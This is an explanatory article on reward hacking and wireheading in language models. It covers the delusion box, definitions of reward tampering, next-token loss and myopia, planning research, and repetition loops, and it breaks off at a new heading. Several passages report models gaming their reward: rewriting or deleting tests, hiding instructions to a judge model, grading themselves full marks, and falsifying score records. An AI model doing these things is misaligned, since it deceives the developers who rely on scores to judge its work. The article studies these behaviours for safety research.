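# Wireheading and reward hacking in language models: how a model can take over its own context or its training signal

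## What do reward hacking and wireheading mean for a language model?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a coding model hacks its reward when it deletes a failing test so that it passes all the remaining ones. Wireheading is reward hacking in which a model controls the measurement instead of improving what is meant to be measured. Researchers developed both ideas mostly for hypothetical agents that see their reward and plan to get more of it. Language models learn rather differently, and what the two terms mean for them depends on the details of their training.

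### Predicting text and writing it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. The text it can read when producing the next token is its context window, and it uses that text to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The first phase of training, pretraining, uses existing documents. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes the general method, in which developers hide part of the data and train the system to fill it in. For a language model, the hidden part is usually the next token.

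The penalty for a poor prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave probability 0.5, about 0.014 bits at probability 0.99, and more than 6.6 bits at 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over the documents.

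Easy text therefore gives a low loss, but during pretraining the model can't control how easy the text is, because other people wrote it. The model makes each prediction from the real preceding tokens (called teacher forcing), so a bad guess at one position does not change what it reads at the next. Positions do affect one another inside the network, but this doesn't change the text. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out, later positions can use values computed at earlier ones, and training tunes those values to be useful at the later positions.

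During generation, by contrast, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program draws one token from them and appends it to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) writes the distribution at step t as p_t = π(· | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt and y_<t is everything the model has written so far. After a few hundred steps, the model may have written most of the text it reads, and an early sentence shifts the probabilities of everything after it.

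### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, which treats it as a policy, something that chooses outputs. They sample complete outputs, called rollouts, score them, and change the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) used REINFORCE, an old and simple version of this method. The model writes a response, which receives a numerical reward. The training program subtracts a running average of past rewards from this reward, then makes the response more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. The update does not depend on how the response got its reward.

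*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured what such training does to a model's probabilities. They became more concentrated, mainly because of the high-reward samples, and the outputs grew more alike. To limit the drift, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model. Training then maximises

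expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of moving away.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several sources of reward: reward models that learn to predict which of two responses people prefer, judge models (language models whose verdict serves as the reward), and programs such as unit tests or checkers of mathematical answers. Each is a proxy for something that developers cannot compute directly. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number, a judge model has its own blind spots, and a program that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same score as a correct derivation. The survey's general account, the proxy compression hypothesis, is that the scorer gives quite different behaviours the same score, and optimisation moves the policy towards whichever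 of them is easiest to produce. The hypothesis is more a way of organising the evidence than a tested law, but it explains why a scorer can be accurate on the outputs its designers had in mind and still fail after heavy optimisation against it.

### The rats and the delusion box

The word wireheading comes from an experiment on rats. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) describes how Olds, a psychologist new to physiological methods, was testing whether rats found electrical stimulation of the midbrain pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock, and Olds found that he could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small pulse of current for each step.

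Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they compared a three-hour period when the lever worked with a 30-minute period when it didn't. The first rat pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. In another test, Olds withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped track with food at both ends and the stimulus halfway along the right arm. The rat stopped at the stimulus and never went on to the food.

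In 1969 the science fiction writer Larry Niven used the word "wirehead" for people with a wire in their brains that gives them pleasure, and AI researchers borrowed the term. If an agent's goal is a reward signal, and the agent can reach whatever produces the signal, it can trigger the reward itself. *Delusion Box* notes Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier argument that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, would find ways to seize its reward channel.

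Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the environment into an inner world and a "delusion box". The inner world produces an observation, the box applies a function to it, and the agent receives only the result. The agent writes this function as part of its action. Initially, the function leaves observations unchanged.

Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent would set it to report the maximum reward of 1 forever, and would not need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it switches by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.67 for r = 0.5. An agent with a fixed goal would feed itself the observations that count as reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility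 for each input it predicts correctly, would program the box to replace inputs it might fail to predict with a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it could learn nothing about the inner world from inputs it had written itself.

The prediction seeker is the closest of these to a language model, since log loss also measures prediction. But Ring and Orseau's agent chooses actions to improve its later predictions, whereas log loss only scores a model's predictions of the text it is given.

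Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the reward an agent should get from the reward it does get. Their example is a chess agent that should get reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A judge looks at the board and issues this inner reward, but the agent observes d(inner reward), where d describes the state of its sensors. The function d leaves the inner reward unchanged when the sensors work properly, but always returns 1 when they are rigged. An agent that maximises expected observed reward will therefore rig its sensors once it can. An agent that maximises the value of the board position has no such incentive, because observed reward isn't part of its objective, but the difficulty is that someone must specify that objective. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device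 that offers perfect pleasant delusions, which the reward maximiser would choose to enter.

These arguments concern agents that observe their reward and plan. A language model in ordinary reinforcement learning typically does neither in the required sense. Its reward goes to the program that updates its parameters and need never appear in its context window. Wireheading can still arise. If a few rollouts happen to influence the scorer and receive high scores as a result, the update makes similar rollouts more likely, whether or not the model represents reward. The theory of ideal agents is therefore good evidence about where an incentive to wirehead exists, but rather weak evidence about whether a given model will learn to exploit it.

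### Where authors draw the lines

Researchers have treated reward hacking as a practical safety problem for about a decade, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recounts, but the same model can still count as reward hacking under one definition and not under another. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the everyday sense, in which an agent exploits flaws to raise its reward without completing the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of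 them is constant.

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), instead use the true reward of a base policy as the threshold for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and a policy counts as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than the base policy.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 coding tasks before training. After training, it passes the tests on 90, but it solved only 40 of those and rigged the tests for the other 50. It hacked its reward 50 times by the everyday definition, but not at all by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it solves more tasks than it did before training. Their definition is useful for deciding whether a training run did net harm. The everyday definition seems better for asking what a model has learned to do, because it applies to single outputs.

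Usage of "wireheading" varies more. Amodei, Olah and colleagues treat it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as a particularly stubborn form of reward hacking, and Africa and Ting likewise call it a subset. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), instead distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to bad behaviour. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide tampering by whether it targets the reward function, the feedback that trains the function, or the function's input. They place the delusion box under input tampering but also describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, so the two categories overlap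 even in their own account.

In discussions of language models, "reward tampering" often refers more narrowly to wireheading by altering the code, files or records that compute the reward. This narrower meaning is the useful one here.

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Defining AI wireheading* defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel, instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal as intended. This test does not depend on which component the agent manipulates. An AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, seizes the world's barometers, or builds a small dome over each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it fails its designers in a different way, because it really has changed the atmosphere. Armstrong admits that the domes could grow and merge until the case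 no longer counts as wireheading.

Applied to language models, these definitions give roughly the following.

| What the model does | Reward hacking? | Wireheading? | Reward tampering (narrow sense)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes needlessly long answers because the reward model favours length | Yes | No | No |
| Writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs | Yes | Disputable | No |
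| Hides an instruction to the judge model in its answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives itself full marks when its own grade is the reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrites the test file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong's dome over the barometer is the debatable entry. In the coding equivalent, the tests run exactly as written, but the program works only on the few inputs they check.

### The scored text and the scorer

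A language model's score depends on a text and on the process that turns the text into a number, and a model might take over either. Taking over the process means editing the tests, steering the judge, or inflating a grade that the model assigns to itself, as the models in Africa and Ting's experiment did. Taking over the text means writing whatever the process scores well, which requires no access to files or graders. For example, if the score rewards predictability, a model can raise it just by writing predictable text.

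Some training methods do reward roughly that. An intrinsic reward is one computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. One example is self-certainty, which averages over the response how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform:

self-certainty = (1/T) × Σ KL(uniform ‖ p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens. The hope is that confident answers tend to be correct. But the score is an average, and a model can raise it by adding easy material, such as a problem it has already solved. The arithmetic is simplest with log loss, where lower is better. A hundred tokens at 1 bit each average 1 bit. Adding 300 tokens at 0.014 bits each lowers the average to about 0.26 bits, although the original hundred are no better than before.

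Padding is reward hacking if the purpose was correct answers. Whether it is also wireheading is harder to decide. In one of Everitt and Hutter's toy worlds, an agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The camera then shows diamonds that aren't there. Padding doesn't falsify the measurement in this way, because the formula and code are unchanged and the text really is as predictable as the score indicates. It therefore counts as gaming under the scheme that separates gaming from tampering. There is also no separate measuring instrument to take over, since the response is both what is being judged and the evidence used to judge it.

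By Armstrong's test, though, padding seems to count as wireheading. The goal is a correct answer, the channel is the model's confidence in its own tokens, and padding raises that confidence without changing the answer. His remark that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder" applies here, because a developer who only wanted predictable text would consider the same output a success.

Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specified reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which the model cannot control its reward signal. A developer can treat padding as a flaw in the specification and score only the answer, so that the model gains nothing from the extra text. But the model would still supply both the answer and the probabilities used to grade it.

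## Does ordinary pretraining reward a model for making its text predictable?

Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its text predictable. Teacher forcing prevents the model's predictions from affecting the text it has to predict, so the model can lower the loss only by matching how often each token follows a given context.

The argument applies to what a model predicts, but not to the computation inside the network, where training does reward preparing for later tokens. Discussions of whether language models are "myopic" have often conflated the two.

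### A choice between two openings

Suppose half the documents in a collection begin with A and half with B. A has only one possible continuation, while B has eight equally likely ones. A model that has learned these frequencies has a loss of 1 bit on the opening, then 0 bits after A or 3 bits after B. Its average loss is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 bits per document.

Now suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9, as if to favour the easier documents. Half the documents still begin with B, and the opening of each of those now costs 3.32 bits instead of 1. Documents that begin with A become cheaper, at 0.15 bits, but this doesn't make up for it:

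½ × 0.15 + ½ × (3.32 + 3) ≈ 3.24 bits

More generally, if the model gives A a probability of q, its loss is

½ log₂(1/q) + ½ log₂(1/(1 − q)) + 1.5

The 1.5 bits are the average loss on the continuations, which does not depend on q. The sum of the other terms is smallest at q = 0.5, the true frequency.

The result reverses if the model writes the documents itself and a program scores its predictions on them. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 writes A nine times out of ten, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × (3.32 + 3), or about 0.77 bits.

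| Probability given to A | Average loss on the real documents | Average loss on the model's own documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.24 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 1 | infinite | 0 bits |

A model that always wrote B followed by the same one of its eight continuations would also have zero loss. On text the model writes itself, average log loss measures only how varied its output is, so a model that always writes the same document gets a perfect score, whatever the document is.

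Training a model on its own text is not enough to create this incentive. The pretraining update treats the text as fixed and makes each of its tokens more likely. If the text is a fresh sample from the model itself, these updates cancel on average, because each token already appears as often as the model predicts. To push the model systematically towards opening A, training must also reward the choice of opening for the low loss that followed, as reinforcement learning does when the reward is the model's confidence in its own text.

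### What "myopic" can mean

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties that people call myopia. A model is cognitively myopic if it doesn't think about the future at all. It is value-myopic if its computation serves only to make the next prediction accurate. It is consequence-blind if it chooses a prediction without regard to the effects of making it. The essay argues that the pretraining objective favours only consequence-blindness.

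Cognitive myopia would make the next prediction worse. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that an article and a noun come next. Whether the article is "a" or "an" depends on the noun, so the best prediction is a sum over possible nouns:

p("an") = sum of p(noun) over the nouns that begin with a vowel sound

If the noun after the article will be "accountant" with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3, the model should give "an" a probability of 0.7. To predict the article, it has to consider which noun will follow. Predicting a strong player's next move in a chess transcript also requires looking ahead, but is harder because the model may have to work out the possible replies to that move.

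Value myopia fails for a different reason, which is that transformers can use computation from one position to help predict tokens at later ones. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely "is", and a model can predict it without knowing where the tower stands. Yet the essay cites interpretability work in which models began retrieving facts about a subject as soon as its name appeared. The tower's location becomes useful if the text mentions it later.

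### Preparing without steering

A commenter on the essay proposed a toy model that shows how training can reward such preparation and still give no reward for steering the text. The data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂), and the model must predict z₁ from x, then z₂ from x and z₁. It has three components:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The function f turns the input into an internal representation, from which g₁ and g₂ make their predictions. As in teacher forcing, g₂ receives the real z₁ from the data. Training adjusts g₁ to reduce the error on z₁ and g₂ to reduce the error on z₂, but it adjusts f to reduce both.

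If f is too small to support both predictions fully, training will trade off accuracy on one against accuracy on the other. Where z₁ is easy to predict, most of f's capacity will go to information about z₂, so the model can lose some accuracy on z₁.

Suppose, as in the choice between A and B, that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in some complicated way when z₁ is 1. A model that steered would predict z₁ = 0 too often so that z₂ would be easier to predict. But this would raise the loss on z₁ without making z₂ any easier, because z₂ comes from the data.

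In the commenter's other example, g₁ hides a message for g₂ in its output. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, and suppose that g₂ is too weak to compute Fibonacci numbers from scratch. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, with the preceding number, 34, hidden in the decimals. If g₂ saw this output, it would only have to add 55 and 34 to get z₂. But g₂ never sees it, so the hidden number doesn't help, and the extra decimals make the prediction of z₁ slightly worse.

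This depends on g₂ receiving the real z₁. If g₂ received the output of g₁ instead, and gradients passed back through that output, training would push f to make g₁ produce whatever helped predict z₂, even if the updates to g₁ itself were still computed without z₂.

In a transformer, attention does the work of the shared representation. Each position stores intermediate results, called keys and values, that later positions read. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write out how the training gradient divides. Up to a constant factor, it is

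Σᵢ [ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ_{j>i} ∇ᵢℓⱼ ]

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the parameters as the network uses them at position i. The term ∇ᵢℓᵢ improves the prediction at position i. The sum over later positions improves the information that position i stores for later predictions to use. The calculation treats the text as a constant, so no term describes a predicted token changing the later text.

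### How much do models prepare for later tokens?

One way researchers test this is to block gradients inside the attention layers, which removes the sum over later positions, and measure how much worse the model gets. Later positions can still use what earlier ones stored, but their losses no longer affect how the earlier computation is trained.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal test of this kind at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The researchers trained four ordinary transformers and four with blocked gradients, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Blocking the gradients hurt performance very little at 117 million parameters and more as the models grew. The researchers published no figures, and the essay warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

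*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) quantifies the same comparison. It contrasts two explanations for why earlier positions contain information that is useful at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position specifically because it will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to be useful later too.

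They first built an artificial task that a small transformer could do well only by pre-caching. The model received a random number at every position, and the correct output was sometimes the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. The model could easily compute each sine as its number arrived, but a single layer could not compute all ten at once. When every position required the sum, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074. With blocked gradients the loss was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. When only one position in a hundred required the sum, the ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance, although it never used most of them.

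The difference was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The losses here are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Blocked gradients | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the blocked-gradient model's by 1.93, or about 94% as much. At this size, then, most of the benefit came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model sacrificed on the current token to help predict later ones. They trained a second model that read the ordinary model's stored results but whose own computations were not used at later positions. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

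Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, blocking gradients hurt performance more as model size increased, as it did in Conjecture's experiments. However, the Pythia runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of the drop in performance may come from having to unlearn pre-caching that the larger models relied on.

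Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with blocked gradients. The two studies used different data and models, and they also blocked gradients at different points. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn earlier results into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after that step. The stricter cut probably explains some of the difference, and because the result depends on where the gradient is cut, neither study gives a definitive measure of how much preparation a language model does.

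Rofin and colleagues also identified a way a model can seem to look ahead without preparing for later tokens. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions will also occur at others where it isn't. They separated this effect from pre-caching in a model trained on random games of Othello. The model represented even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the squares that do. Both shared parameters and gradients from later positions contributed to its representation of these irrelevant squares.

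Networks also predict better when they can separate prediction from preparation for later tokens. Monea and colleagues inserted an extra step after each token, so that one step stored information for later and the other made the prediction. This lowered the loss at all five sizes they tried, by 0.042 for the model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 for the one with 1.68 billion. They interpret the gain as evidence that prediction and preparation compete inside an ordinary transformer.

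Much of the improvement came from the additional computation, though. A control model with the same extra step but no separation also improved, and the model with separation beat it by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. This is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found with a different method. Both results suggest that models of this size sacrifice a little accuracy on the current token.

### Planning a rhyme

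Interpretability researchers have looked for foresight more directly, by finding the internal representation of a coming word and changing it. The best-known case is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025 in their online Transformer Circuits Thread. After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", called features, were already active at the line break.

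When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and wrote different words leading up to it. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the features.

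Smaller models plan less, or at least less visibly. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No representation of "habit" affected the output until the last word, so they concluded the model had improvised. The same model sometimes planned when solving programming problems. When it opened the bracket of a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it already represented the "2" it would need later in (n+2). Suppressing that representation made it write a recursive function, which failed the tests.

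Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits it, which they call backward planning. They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences like the one about financial records. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that called for it, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

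Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, traced how three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". They created 500 artificial tokens and varied only the component of each that distinguishes words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. The models' preference between "a" and "an" followed that component, although no model had seen the tokens before. At the position of the article, the models predicted the word that would come next and used its sound. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, even Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often missed "an", but predicting the word was probably easier in Kim and Lee's test because they asked for translations, so the prompt already contained the word.

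The results for couplets conflict. When Hanna and Ameisen injected a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen models used it about 40% of the time, and the rest of the second line changed too. But the changed line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original line did, so they saw forward planning without much backward planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model complete what was left. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the line itself led towards the rhyme. Results were similar for lines written under an injected rhyme.

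Maar and colleagues probably had the more sensitive test, because they derived each intervention from the average difference between many example lines, whereas Hanna and Ameisen selected individual features by a rule that missed many. But Maar and colleagues' measure counts even a slight lean towards a rhyme, and a line can lean towards a rhyme without being planned around it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a reason for caution about any evidence that comes only from reading a model's internal state, because the model may not use the information found there. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because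 they still took the rhyme from the rhyming word itself rather than from the line break.

Rofin and colleagues reached a related conclusion about Gemma 2. They trained a simple map to predict tokens several positions ahead from the model's internal state. The features that mattered most for later positions contributed less to this map than the features that helped predict the next token, which fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis. How far ahead models look depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a short horizon in models trained on strings from a formal grammar, where local rules determine most tokens, and a longer one in models trained to find paths.

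Most of these experiments used models that were trained further after pretraining, but pretraining alone seems to produce some planning. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, which have had only pretraining, although instruction-tuned versions scored higher. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned, though less successfully.

People who write couplets choose early words to suit a later one, and a model has to reproduce this habit to predict their words well. Writing a line to end in "rabbit" can therefore look like steering even if the model is only reproducing the habit. It would be steering in the sense of the two openings if the model gave the "rabbit" line a probability higher than its real frequency *because* the rest would then be easier to predict. A test for hidden incentives would have to compare the model's probabilities with real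 frequencies in this way. None of these experiments does, so they provide evidence of foresight but little evidence about steering.

Teacher forcing may make planning less necessary. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" is penalized only once, when it predicts the article. The training text then supplies the correct "an" for the next prediction. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from whatever article it produced, which may put it under more pressure to plan.

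### What the objective leaves open

Training on a consequence-blind objective does not guarantee a consequence-blind model. Training corrects steering where it distorts predictions on the training text; in the example of the two openings, steering raises the loss by 0.74 bits per document. Training would not correct a tendency that appeared only when the model was generating text, because the model doesn't generate text during pretraining. The loss doesn't favour such a tendency either, so it would have to arise as a side effect of something else the model learned. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions the view that predicting the solutions to hard problems may require goal-directed structures inside the network, which might then pursue goals of their own. That is a reason to look for steering in pretrained models, but it isn't evidence that they steer.

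A consequence-blind model can still produce harmful output. If it accurately predicts a manipulative author, it will write manipulative text, and if it predicts someone seeking power, it will write text aimed at gaining power for that person.

The argument also becomes less clear when a model predicts itself. The essay's author reports that larger models often notice that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training data. One commenter doubted this and asked for a reproducible example. Others said they had seen it too but didn't supply one. If it does happen, the correct prediction is no longer well defined, because a probability of 0.5 for A is right if the model expects to write A half the time, and 0.9 is right if it expects to write A nine times out of ten.

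Finally, new training text increasingly comes from models. This changes little within a single training run, since the text is still fixed before the run begins, but one model's output becomes part of what the next model has to predict. Suppose half of the next collection comes from a model that writes A 90% of the time, and the other half comes from people. A now opens 70% of the documents, and an honest model's average loss falls from 2.5 bits to about 1.78. The text has become more predictable, although no training run rewarded any model for making it so. An incentive would appear only if developers favoured models whose output made the next collection easier to predict.

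## What goes wrong in the context window when nothing is being trained?

After training ends, a model can still fill its context window with predictable text, even though nothing rewards it for doing so. Each token it writes becomes input for the next prediction, so a slight tendency to repeat a phrase, stay on a theme or rely on an earlier guess can grow stronger. Most of these failures only resemble wireheading, because there is no score for the model to raise. But if the context window contains a score or other feedback, a model can find ways to raise the score while its parameters stay fixed. In one experiment, models did so by falsifying the record that the score depended on.

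### Searching for the likeliest text

Developers must choose a decoding method to turn a model's probabilities into text. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and searches for the text with the highest overall probability.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on GPT-2 Large. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits.

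| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search favor predictable text, and the model's loss on their output was about a sixth of its loss on human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most likely text is not what a person would write, because people avoid stating the obvious. Nucleus sampling, which they proposed, ignores the least probable tokens and samples from the rest.

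Plain sampling erred in the opposite direction, producing text that was less predictable than human text. GPT-2 gave a little probability to each of thousands of unsuitable tokens, so sampling sometimes picked one, and the text after it became harder to predict. This is some evidence that pretrained models don't have a strong hidden tendency to steer towards predictable text when they generate, because such a tendency should have made GPT-2's samples more predictable than human text. The errors could still have masked a weak tendency.

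Beam search comes close to reward hacking because it uses probability as a proxy for quality and finds text that scores well but reads badly. But the developers' search program exploits the proxy, while the model only supplies the scores. The same thing happens when a program samples many responses and keeps the one that a reward model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, selecting more strongly for a flawed score inevitably improves true quality at first and then reduces it.

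### How a loop builds up

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. They gave a model with 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised it more until it levelled off, and it rose faster in sentences that were more probable to begin with.

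Greedy decoding gets stuck repeating itself because each sentence it writes makes a copy of that sentence more probable. Once the copy becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding writes it, which makes the next copy more probable still. Sampling can escape by drawing a different token before the probability of repetition gets too high.

Repeating text in a model's context can greatly increase the probability it assigns to that text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, which cut the log loss on that token from about 5 bits to almost nothing. Repeating sequences of random words also raised their probability. When the researchers kept only two adjacent tokens the same and replaced everything around them, the probability that the second would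 follow the first still rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions.

Yan and colleagues also counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that raises the probability of repeated words is therefore predicting human text correctly. But people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found consecutive repeats in only 0.02% of sentences in a Wikipedia-based collection.

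A perfect predictor could still fall into a sentence loop. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a sentence endlessly, and in all the others each further copy has a probability of 0.1. After n further copies, the odds that the document is an endless one are about

0.001 × 10ⁿ

The odds are even after three copies and 100 to 1 after five, so the predictor should give the next copy a probability of about 0.55 after three and 0.99 after five. This inference is correct when somebody else wrote the document, but not when the predictor generated the copies itself.

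Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, saw this pattern in a small transformer they trained to find paths through a graph. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the model's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

Much of the copying depends on components called induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them with the sequence A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that mark and makes its token, C, more probable. This circuit is enough in a two-layer model, but larger models have more complicated ones. *Resource Consumption Threats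 in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that particular neurons then amplify the copying signal, and that a separate mechanism for repetition works in parallel.

Researchers disagree about whether repetitive output comes from the training data or the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by repetitiveness and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. Other researchers attribute the repetition to copying circuits in the network, such as induction heads. The two accounts seem compatible, since repetition in the data also affects whether induction heads form.

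The effect also occurs in speech. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the recent output of two speech models that had not yet used it. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

None of this is wireheading. A loop has a very low log loss, but no one is measuring it and the model gains nothing from it. Training that rewards low entropy can also produce repetitive text, but in that case repetition raises the score.

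### Loops in reasoning models

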